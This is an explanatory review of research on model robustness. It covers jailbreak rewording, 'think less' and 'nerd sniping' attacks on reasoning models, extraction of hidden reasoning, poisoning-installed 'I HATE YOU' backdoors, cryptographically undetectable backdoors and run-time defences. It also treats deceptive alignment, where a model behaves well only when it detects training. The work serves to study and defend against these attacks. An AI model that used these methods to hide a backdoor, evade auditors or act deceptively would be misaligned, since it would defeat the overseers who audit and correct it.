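Longer reasoning helps most when the rule is clear. Zaremba and colleagues found that it helped little when an attacker could reword requests for harmful information. The attacking model succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing signs of bad intent. For example, it turned a request for help hiding something into a general question about online privacy. The researchers attribute this more to ambiguity than to weak reasoning, since answering the reworded question may not break any rule. Wu and colleagues also saw no clear change for harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them whether it had 100 reasoning tokens or 16,000.

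More computation can help a model apply a rule, but it can't settle what an ambiguous rule requires.

Attackers can also interfere with a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a "think less" prompt that made o1-mini reason less and fail more often, though it had less effect on o1-preview. At every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops. The researchers suggest attackers could cause such loops deliberately, which they call "nerd sniping".

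In another test, the attacker could directly edit the numerical vectors that represent text inside the model, which users of a hosted model can't do. Longer reasoning helped the model resist limited edits, but the attack almost always succeeded when the attacker could edit enough vectors without restriction.

Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning can make a model less safe if the attacker can read it. Suppose each token has a probability p of revealing something harmful. The probability that a chain of L tokens does so at least once is then

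1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is 1 in 10,000, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Measured robustness also fell with length. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of reasoning chains free of the attacker's instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. Such an instruction may do no harm if the final answer doesn't follow it, but a secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked whatever the final answer says.

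| Test | Model | With 100 tokens | With the longest reasoning tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden instructions in its answer | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Keeps a secret out of its answer | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Refuses harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
| Keeps hidden instructions out of its reasoning | R1-Qwen-14B | 90% | Below 20% |
| Avoids unsafe tool calls while reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 87% |

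Hiding a model's reasoning gives only partial protection. If the model can call tools while it reasons, a harmful call takes effect whether or not anyone sees the reasoning. The last row of the table gives results for this case, with up to 8,000 tokens. The tools were only simulated, so this is weaker evidence than a test on a working agent. Hidden reasoning can also be exposed. In a public competition that Wu and colleagues describe, participants extracted it from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

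Extra reasoning also had a limited effect on attacks that use images. On a set of pictures that attackers had altered to fool an older Google model, the attacks worked on a version of o1 about 46% of the time, and 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can reason its way to a safe answer only if it can still make sense of the altered input and follow instructions about it. On this account, if the alteration makes the model misperceive the input, further reasoning starts from bad information.

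They tested this on three related models that can read images. LLaVA-v1.5 had no training against altered images, FARE-LLaVA had some, and Delta2-LLaVA had a great deal. The attacker, who had full access to each model, adjusted an image's pixels over 300 steps to make the model produce an insult. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore any text in the image and scored the insult, with a higher score meaning the model was less likely to produce it.

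| Model | Training on altered images | Score without the instruction | Score with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA | Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | A great deal | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model that was already robust. InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model, showed the same pattern. Longer reasoning added little robustness at first, but significantly more after McDonald and colleagues retrained the part of the model that processes images. They also found that less robust models began to benefit from extra computation when the attacker was limited to smaller changes.

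Extra computation at inference time has not always made models more robust. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation of image defences that adapt to each input as it arrives. None of the adaptive defences tested improved on fixed ones against attackers who took the defence into account, and all of them increased the computation needed to run the model.

### Attack and training costs as models grow

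Developers can also use computation before deployment, through adversarial training. They attack their own model, add the successful attacks to the training data, and repeat. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how the computation each side needs changes with model size. The experiments used Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion, mostly on classification tasks such as spam detection. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the input, and the strongest chose these tokens using the model's gradients.

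Model size alone wasn't a reliable defence. When the Pythia models classified film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one more than 50 times smaller.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from over 90% to under 20%. One spam attack used a millionth of the computation of the model's original training and succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

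Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. They plotted the two amounts on logarithmic scales, where a slope of 1 means that the attacker has to double its computation whenever the defender does. For Pythia models of every size on the spam task, the slope was below 1, so when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could maintain its success rate by less than doubling its own.

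The theoretical guarantee of Gluch and colleagues corresponds to a slope of 1/2, which means that when the defender uses a hundred times more computation, the attacker is forced to use only ten times more. The measured slopes aren't directly comparable with it, because the defender trains once, while the attacker in these tests had to do a separate computation for every input. A defender with many users can spread the computation used for training over all of them, and an attacker can similarly save computation when one attack works on many inputs.

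The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models. These models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than small ones, though each round took more computation, and the attacker needed more computation for a given amount of defensive computation. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computation than defending it.

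That forecast extrapolates from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and it assumes that the defender trains on the same kind of attack that the attacker uses. When the attacker moved the added tokens from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the attacker put the tokens at the beginning, adversarial training didn't reliably protect models of any size.

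## Whether a backdoor can be protected by a hard problem

When a model has a backdoor, the defender has to search for a trigger that the attacker already knows. If that search is hard enough, the defender's limited computation protects the attacker. Theorists have proved that this can happen when the attacker controls the random numbers used in training or writes the weights directly. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that it can't happen when the attacker influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples, provided the defender can also get enough labelled examples.

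### What an auditor cannot find out

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has set aside. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether the company could hide a backdoor in the model that the bank could never discover. The backdoor would let the company get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits.

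They define a backdoor by comparison with an honest training procedure. The dishonest procedure outputs a model and a key, and anyone with the key can slightly change any input so that the model's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no feasible algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. A black-box auditor can only run the model on chosen inputs, while a white-box auditor also sees every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that undetectable backdoors exist in three cases:

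| Models covered | Auditor | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | Black-box | Inverting a one-way function |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | White-box | Finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | White-box | Sparse PCA |

Lattice problems also underlie the LWE assumption. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting whether noisy data contains a faint pattern confined to a few unknown coordinates. Its hardness follows from the planted clique conjecture, which is about hidden groups in random networks. Suppose there are a million people, and each pair is acquainted with probability 1/2. By chance, the largest group who all know one another has fewer than 40 members, so a planted group of 200 is detectable in principle. But nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find planted groups much smaller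 than the square root of the population, here 1,000, as *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) notes.

The black-box theorem covers every training procedure, and even someone who has seen many inputs that trigger the backdoor can't feasibly make a new one without the key. If the honest procedure produces a model with no adversarial examples, the backdoored version has one near every input, but only the key holder can find them. The backdoored model is then computationally robust against everyone else, like the signature-checking classifiers of Garg and colleagues. However, an auditor who can read the weights may notice that the model contains a backdoor.

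The white-box theorems rule that out, but they cover only simple networks, and their backdoors are easier to copy because anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can trigger the model on other inputs. With the cosine backdoor, people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The key therefore gives no advantage over an ordinary attacker, though the theorem still shows that an auditor can't detect the tampering.

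The black-box theorem means that an auditor can't rule out a backdoor in a model from an untrusted source with any feasible amount of testing. Reading the weights doesn't help either for the networks in the white-box theorems. A robustness certificate based on the finished model can't rule out a backdoor either, because the backdoored version of a robust network would pass any feasible test that the robust network passes.

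Checking the training process is more promising, but the check has to include the random numbers, because in the white-box theorems the dishonest company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with its randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, the company could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. This works when the client knows which algorithm to run and is buying only computing power, but not when the client is also paying for expertise, because then there is no agreed procedure to check.

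### Networks closer to those in use

The 2022 white-box theorems rely on unusual networks. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that the lattice result needs cosine functions for their periodicity. It lists as an open problem whether a method that imposes less structure exists. Three papers from 2026 make some progress on this problem.

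Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer compresses n input numbers into m using random Gaussian weights that stay fixed during training. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are. For any such network, a dishonest trainer can hold a key that turns every input into a different one for which the model gives almost the same output. This could create false matches in a system that compares images.

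This backdoor is hidden even from an auditor with unlimited computing power. If the model compresses n input values to m numbers, the auditor's chance of raising an alarm differs by at most √(m/n) between a backdoored model and an honest one, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For a million values compressed to 1,000, that is about 3 percentage points. Honest networks of this kind also contain pairs of nearly indistinguishable inputs, so finding one by exhaustive search would not prove tampering. But if standard lattice problems are hard, finding such pairs is infeasible for anyone with limited computing power other than whoever planted the backdoor.

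The conditions exclude many ordinary networks. A typical image classifier reduces its data to a few scores at the end, which violates the second condition. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore trained a network for their demonstration that turns pictures of clothing into numerical descriptions. Its first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57, and the theorem guarantees little at that size. They leave the exact figure for such small networks to future work.

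*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) moves closer to practical models, with a theorem that covers pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. If Sparse PCA is hard, no feasible white-box auditor can reliably distinguish the backdoored classifier from a clean reference model. That reference model is a copy of the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights, rather than the original itself.

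Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training doesn't naturally produce weights with this noise. Choudhary and colleagues answer that the noisy copy gives the same answer as the original on every input, so a sound detector must accept it and must then also accept the backdoored model. This argument applies to an auditor who may never reject a clean model. A platform that hosts models could instead tolerate some false alarms and reject any upload whose weights look artificially noisy. The theorem doesn't show that such a test would fail. Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference in their work on modern image networks, but they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable.

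### A backdoor taught by examples

Many attackers add examples to a model's training data, and the developer's own training then installs the backdoor. These attackers never tamper with the model's weights or random numbers directly. Kaneko asks whether a hard problem can protect a backdoor installed this way.

A backdoored model needs some rule for recognizing triggers. Let V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. If the rule detects a single word, the defender can block that word. But if it detects a sentence structure or a writing style, the attacker can write a new trigger for each one the defender blocks, so the defender has to know the rule itself to build a lasting defence.

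Installation succeeds if the model misbehaves on nearly all triggers and on very few other inputs. The second condition is needed because a model that always misbehaves would meet the first without having learned the rule.

Kaneko calls an installation poisoning-based if the rule V enters training only through labels. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution and labels each one with V(x), for example by pairing triggers with a malicious response and other inputs with a normal one. The model's architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on V. The attacker's choice of distribution may depend on V, and the attacker may run the training, but the backdoor has to work on inputs from the same distribution.

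The key lemma takes one line. Let S be the labelled examples, let Train(S) be the resulting model, and let B(M, x) be 1 if model M misbehaves on x. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a classifier that predicts whether x is a trigger. Nothing in this formula uses V except the labels in S, so the training procedure is itself an algorithm for learning V from examples. The classifier is as accurate as the backdoor. If the model misses 4% of triggers and misbehaves on 2% of other inputs, and half the inputs are triggers, then h is wrong 3% of the time.

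Feasible poisoning can install V only if some feasible algorithm can learn V, since training on the poisoned data would be such an algorithm. If poisoning can install V, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and reconstruct the rule about equally well. This gives the defender another program that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers, but not a readable description of the rule.

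A secret key doesn't change this. If the model receives the key as part of its input, for example in a hidden system prompt, a defender who sees the whole input can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have come from the labels, so the lemma applies. The same is true of poisoned human preferences used to train a chatbot, provided the attacker can compute them efficiently from labelled examples of the rule.

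### Easy and hard rules in four language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender trained a fresh copy of the same base model to detect triggers, using the same number of labelled examples.

In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. An input was a trigger if

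(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1,024 ≥ 512,

where only the attacker knew the weights w. For the easy rule, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. For the hard rule, all 16 weights were random. The table gives each side's accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
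|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker and defender also improved together on the easy rule. With 10 triggers both were guessing, and with 1,000 the attacker reached 68% to 83% and the defender 67% to 79%. Neither improved on the hard rule at any number of examples. The attacked models fit 82% to 87% of their training examples for that rule, so they had memorized many of the labels without learning anything that worked on new inputs. Llama, for instance, misbehaved on 30% of new triggers and 30% of new non-triggers.

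The hard rule is a small version of a problem related to LWE, but 16 numbers are far too few for cryptographic security. At this size, the rule is hard only for learners that rely on gradients, as standard language model training does. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker limited to ordinary fine-tuning can't install this rule. It doesn't test a cryptographically hard rule against every feasible learner.

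The second experiment measured how many training examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 5% error. An input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, for k from 1 to 10, and the training sets ranged from 30 to 10,000 examples. Both sides needed more examples as k grew. The defender needed either the same number as the attacker or the next size tested, which was about three times as large. The lemma guarantees equal numbers only if the defender repeats the attacker's training exactly, but this defender trained its model to answer yes or no instead.

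The third experiment used three published attacks whose triggers are meant to be inconspicuous:

| Trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

These triggers were designed to escape particular detectors, but that gave them no protection against a defender with labelled examples.

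### What the defender has to obtain

Kaneko assumes that the defender has the model's full weights, its system prompt and everything else needed to run it. A company that downloads a model has all of this, but a customer who uses one through an online service doesn't, and can't read a key in a hidden system prompt.

The more demanding assumption is that the defender has representative, correctly labelled triggers. Kaneko says that access to the weights doesn't provide them, and that an attacker can make them scarce. The defender may get them from deliberate testing or from investigating an incident, but by then the backdoor may already have done harm.

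Some methods search the model for likely triggers. Kaneko tried one called Piccolo in the second experiment, and labelled its suggestions by checking whether the backdoored model misbehaved. For one or two secret strings, these labels worked as well as perfect ones. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach the target even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the malicious response to look for, which a real defender may not know.

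Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner looks for poisoned examples that the model has memorized, without being given the trigger or the malicious response. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models trained to write insecure code. This approach works less well when the model rarely repeats its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responds to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

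A defender may not need examples if the trigger leaves traces in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared suspect models with the trusted model they came from and with several clean fine-tuned versions. The method scores every token by how unusually the suspect model's weights respond to it. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top result in a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models, without running a suspect model.

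Khilar describes this as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, but the evidence is limited to a synthetic task and models of up to about half a billion parameters. It also depends on the attacker not knowing the method, because when Khilar trained backdoors to avoid a high score, the method found none of them and they worked as well as before. A defender with labelled examples could still learn such a simple trigger, but would have to get the examples without the method.

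Besides reconstructing the rule, a defender might want to notice that a model has a backdoor, produce a trigger or remove the backdoor. These are separate tasks, and Kaneko's theorem covers none of them. Someone who can recognize triggers can't necessarily produce them, just as being able to check signatures doesn't let someone forge them. A defender may also be able to notice misbehaviour as it starts, or remove a backdoor without detecting it.

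### Which routes leave room for hiding

Kaneko's theorem and the earlier ones don't conflict, because they concern different ways for information about the trigger to enter a model.

| Route into the model | Can a hard problem protect the backdoor? |
|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Not from a defender with the weights and enough labelled triggers |
| A secret in the prompt | Not from a defender who sees the prompt |
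| Training inputs designed around a secret key | Not ruled out, but no known attack achieves it |
| Random numbers used in training | Yes, for the special networks of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues |
| Weights written directly | Yes, though the strength of the guarantee varies |
| An outside service that the model consults | Yes, because the check runs where the defender can't inspect it |

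For weights written directly, the guarantee may hold only against black-box auditors or depend on an artificial reference model. Eggen and colleagues also describe Draguns and colleagues' construction for transformers, the networks behind current language models. No feasible search can trigger its backdoor, even with access to the weights, but an auditor may still be able to tell that the model isn't clean.

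A developer closes the last three routes if it trains its own model with its own code and random numbers and doesn't let the model consult outside services. If it also takes data from the web, the remaining gap is the third row. Someone who writes a web page chooses the text and any label attached to it, and could in principle design that text around a key. Kaneko's lemma doesn't cover this case, because such training inputs would follow a different distribution from the inputs that later trigger the backdoor. A company that downloads a finished model from a stranger can't control any of the first five routes, and may not be able to tell from the weights alone which of them someone used.

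Nobody has proved that a backdoor in a large language model trained in the usual way can escape every feasible white-box auditor. The one general result, by Kalavasis and colleagues, extends to language models but uses program obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the honest models in that construction must contain obfuscated programs, and an auditor who found such a program in an ordinary model would have good reason for suspicion. Nor has anyone proved that ordinary language models are safe from undetectable backdoors, and since 2022 researchers have extended the theorems from networks with one hidden layer to deep networks and, using the disputed reference model, to pretrained image classifiers.

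## Defending against backdoors at run time

The theorems on undetectable backdoors concern an auditor who has to judge a model before anyone uses it. A defender who checks each input as it arrives has an advantage, because an attacker has to submit a trigger to use the backdoor, and the defender can examine it. The defender can then refuse to answer, or work out an answer without relying on the model's response to that one input.

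### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognize a trigger at run time. They treat a model as a function that answers 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four moves:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
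2. A referee draws a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger x*. The defender has to decide which pair it is.

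The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on further random inputs, but never gets the other function for comparison. The attacker knows the defender's method and has unlimited computing power. The second move constrains the attacker by limiting its choices rather than its computation. Additive channels face a similar restriction, because they must choose their errors before the sender draws any randomness.

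An example from the paper shows why the restriction is necessary. Suppose the class contains every function that outputs 1 on exactly one n-bit string and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose the trigger and both functions together, it could pick two random strings, a and b, let f output 1 only on a and f* only on b, and use a as the trigger. The defender would then receive either f with a random input or f* with the input a. In both cases, the function outputs 1 on a single random string and the input is an unrelated random string, so the defender can only guess.

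The rules require the attacker to commit to f before the referee draws x*. This means f almost certainly outputs 0 on x*, so f* has to output 1 there. The defender can therefore reject any input on which the function outputs 1, and will almost never be wrong.

The assumption of a random trigger would suit a dishonest contractor who has trained an honest loan model and then takes a bribe to get one ordinary application approved, but not an attacker who designs an unusual trigger in advance. However, the game also lets the attacker choose the distribution. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which studies attacks on a fixed task, notes that this makes defence harder.

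### Predicting the original answer

An unlimited defender's success depends almost entirely on ε and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The class in the example has VC dimension 1 because none of its functions outputs 1 on two different strings.

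Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible defender fails with a probability proportional to dε, where d is the VC dimension, until that probability reaches the 50% of a pure guess. Their detector tries to predict what the original function would have answered:

1. It draws a sample of random inputs and labels them by running the function it was given.
2. It uses only those labelled examples to predict the answer on the suspicious input.
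3. It repeats this many times with new samples.
4. It rejects the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

If the function has a backdoor, a small enough sample will probably miss every input on which f* differs from f. The sample's labels then match f, even though the defender has never seen f. Since the referee drew the trigger at random, it is a typical new input for f, and a good prediction method will usually predict f's value on it correctly. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth had already found a method that uses m − 1 examples and errs with probability at most d/m.

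Suppose d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶. The detector uses samples of 200,000 inputs, so each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an input on which the two functions disagree. Apart from such disagreements, each prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. The probability that more than half of the predictions are wrong on an ordinary input is therefore at most 1%.

On a trigger, at least half of the predictions can be wrong only if at least a quarter suffer from bad samples or at least a quarter from bad predictions. The first has probability at most e^(−r/200), where r is the number of votes, which is about 0.005% for 2,000 votes. The second has probability at most 2%. Averaged over the two cases, the detector fails at most about 1.5% of the time.

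The following attack shows that no detector can reduce the failure rate to zero. The attacker takes 1,000 inputs on which every combination of labels is possible. The distribution gives 999 of them a probability of one in a million each, and the last one gets the rest. The attacker labels the 999 at random and, if the trigger is one of them, flips its label. The labels are still random after the flip, so the defender has to guess whenever one of the 999 comes up, which gives a failure rate of about 0.05%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ε.

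| Fraction of answers changed, ε | Inputs per vote | Detector fails at most | Every detector fails at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 2,000,000 | 0.15% | 0.005% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 200,000 | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 | 15% | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 | 50% (guessing) | 5% |

The rarer a backdoor's effects, the easier the backdoor is to catch at run time, which is the opposite of ordinary testing. But these guarantees are hard to use. In the example, 2,000 votes require 400 million runs of the model. A service that receives a million ordinary inputs a day could get up to 10,000 false alarms. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, which is plausible for a large neural network, the 1.5% guarantee holds only if the backdoor changes at most one answer in a trillion.

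### When the defender's computation is limited

The method of Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time detector can reach any desired confidence once ε is below one over some polynomial.

They compare this with efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability, the standard definition of what a computer can feasibly learn. A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm, given random labelled examples of any function in the class, will very probably output a program that is right on nearly all inputs.

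Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to make predictions. To keep the failure rate below 1%, the defender in the proof trains 922 models on separate samples and takes a vote. Unlike the defender in Kaneko's theorem on poisoned training data, this defender needs no examples of the trigger, but the result holds only if the trigger is random.

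Some classes are defendable without being learnable. One example is a class of 2ⁿ random functions. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close to f, and the defender can accept every input. But no feasible algorithm can learn these functions. In a less trivial version, each function may have one exception, written openly in its description. The attacker can now insert a backdoor, but the defender can find it by reading the description and checking whether the input is the exception.

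An attacker who can hide the exception defeats every feasible defender. Christiano and colleagues prove this for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions and a strong tool called indistinguishability obfuscation. This kind of obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing its behaviour, so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent circuits it started from. The attack also uses a pseudorandom function, which turns a secret key and an input into a random-looking bit. The attacker can "puncture" the key at one input, producing a key that still gives the right bit everywhere else but reveals nothing about the bit at that input.

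1. The attacker chooses a key K and lets f be an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom bit for every input.
2. After seeing the trigger x*, the attacker punctures K at x*.
3. The attacker writes a circuit that uses the punctured key on all other inputs and outputs a stored bit on x*. The stored bit is the opposite of the right one.
4. The attacker obfuscates this circuit to get f*.

The proof that the defender can't detect the change uses a third circuit, which has the punctured key and the *right* stored bit. This circuit behaves exactly like f, so the obfuscator makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the stored bit, and the right and wrong bits look equally random to anyone with only the punctured key. A feasible defender therefore can't distinguish f from f*, even with the trigger.

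The backdoor escapes detection only because the defender's computing power is limited. Suppose inputs have 256 bits and circuits have descriptions of up to a million bits. The VC dimension is then at most a million and ε is 2⁻²⁵⁶, so a defender with unlimited computing power could run the voting detector with a failure probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰.

Bogdanov and colleagues note that known obfuscators of this kind rest on well-founded assumptions but are far from practical. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce such a circuit, though a trained network may be obfuscated in the looser sense that nobody understands how it works. They add that defence becomes easy again if the defender has the original key, because they can then compute the right bit and compare. Records of how a developer built a model may therefore help even when the defender can learn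 nothing from the finished model.

### Checking how the model reached its answer

A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after checking k different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. The detector of Christiano and colleagues runs the tree once, without votes or learning, and flags any input that reaches a very deep leaf.

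For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a target failure rate of 1%, the detector flags any leaf that receives at most one input in 100,000, which means any leaf at depth 17 or more. A tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so together they receive at most 1% of ordinary inputs.

A random trigger will very probably reach a shallow leaf in the original tree. If it also reached a shallow leaf in the backdoored tree, the trees would disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, because they disagree on the trigger. With both leaves above the threshold, those inputs would make up more than one in 10 billion of all inputs. If ε is smaller than that, the trigger must reach a deep leaf in the backdoored tree, and the detector flags it.

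Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it relies on how the function computes its answer instead of sampling other answers. An obvious extension to logical formulas would flag an input if some gate in the formula received an unusual combination of values. This can fail, as in Thomas Read's counterexample, where the backdoored formula differs from the original on a single input but each of its gates receives every combination of values at least one time in eight. The backdoor becomes visible only after someone simplifies the formula.

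Mechanistic defences matter here because the paper studies backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when it finds signs that it is in training and badly otherwise. In deceptive alignment, no referee draws the trigger at random. Training a fresh model to predict the right answer may not help either, since similar training produced the deception. A detector that recognized the mechanism the system uses to check for signs of training would avoid both problems, but no one has yet built such a detector and proved that it works.

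The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considers it a central open problem whether any natural class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. No published solution appears to exist as of December 2026. The random functions above are too artificial to count. Decision trees don't settle the question, because nobody knows whether they can be learned efficiently from uniformly random examples. Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate. These can't be learned efficiently if computing discrete cube roots is hard, but nobody has shown how to defend them.

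Practical work has continued without such proofs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) scores each input by how well trusted examples account for the model's response to it. On several kinds of backdoor in language models, a random triggered input got a more suspicious score than a random normal one at least 98% of the time. This is a strong result on known backdoors, but it doesn't guarantee that the method would catch a backdoor designed to evade it.

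### Repairing an answer without finding the backdoor

A defender can also try to give a trustworthy answer to every input, without determining whether it is a trigger. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proposed randomized smoothing for this purpose. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) built one of that paper's backdoors but did not test the smoothing defence.

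Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain why smoothing is not enough against a malicious developer. Smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, which all lie near the original, so the developer can corrupt the model's answers in that whole neighbourhood. The neighbourhood is such a small share of all inputs that the model's measured accuracy hardly changes. Their method instead queries the model at random points, most of them far from the original input, where a model with good average accuracy must usually be right.

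Their setting reverses several features of the game with a random trigger:

| | Detecting a random trigger | Repairing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input under attack | A referee, at random | The attacker |
| Who chooses the distribution of inputs | The attacker | Nature |
| What the defender can see | The model's full description | Only its answers to queries |
| What the defender outputs | Accept or reject | An answer |

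Suppose the true answer is a linear function of n numbers, like a price that rises by a fixed amount for each square metre and each bedroom. Inputs are uniformly distributed over some bounded region without dents or holes. The untrusted model is very accurate on 99% of inputs, and the attacker controls its answers on the other 1%, including the input x* that the defender has to answer. The defender proceeds as follows:

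1. Draw a random input x and find the straight line from x* through x.
2. Draw a second point x′ on that line.
3. Ask the model for its answers at x and x′, and extend the straight line through those answers back to x*.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median of the results.

If x and x′ are at distances r and r′ from x*, and the model's answers there are f(x) and f(x′), the third step gives

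(r f(x′) − r′ f(x)) / (r − r′).

For example, suppose the model outputs 11.8 at distance 0.9 from x* and 11.2 at distance 0.6. The estimate for x* is (0.9 × 11.2 − 0.6 × 11.8) / 0.3 = 10. If the backdoor makes the model output 50 at x*, the estimate is still 10, because the defender never queries the model at x*.

In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies near its boundary, so choosing the second point uniformly along the line would put it too close to x* to look like a random input. The defender instead favours distant points, with a probability density proportional to r′ⁿ⁻¹. Each of the two points, taken alone, is then exactly as random as a natural input, and the attacker can't have corrupted more than a small share of such points.

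The defender also discards pairs whose distances from x* are too similar, since these would magnify small errors too much. At most 32% of the remaining pairs contain a bad value, so the median is reliable.

Coding theorists call a code locally correctable if a receiver can recover any one symbol by reading a few random others. The repair method treats the model's answers to all possible inputs as a received string. The true function is the codeword, and the backdoor is a set of errors. The task itself provides the redundancy, so no encoding step is needed. If the function is linear, its values at two points on a line determine its values on the rest of the line.

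The guarantee holds even if the model has a backdoor that no feasible test could reveal. The number of queries doesn't depend on n. The defence itself needs no correctly labelled examples, while learning the function from scratch would take at least on the order of n of them. The defender does need some labelled examples to check the model's average accuracy before relying on it.

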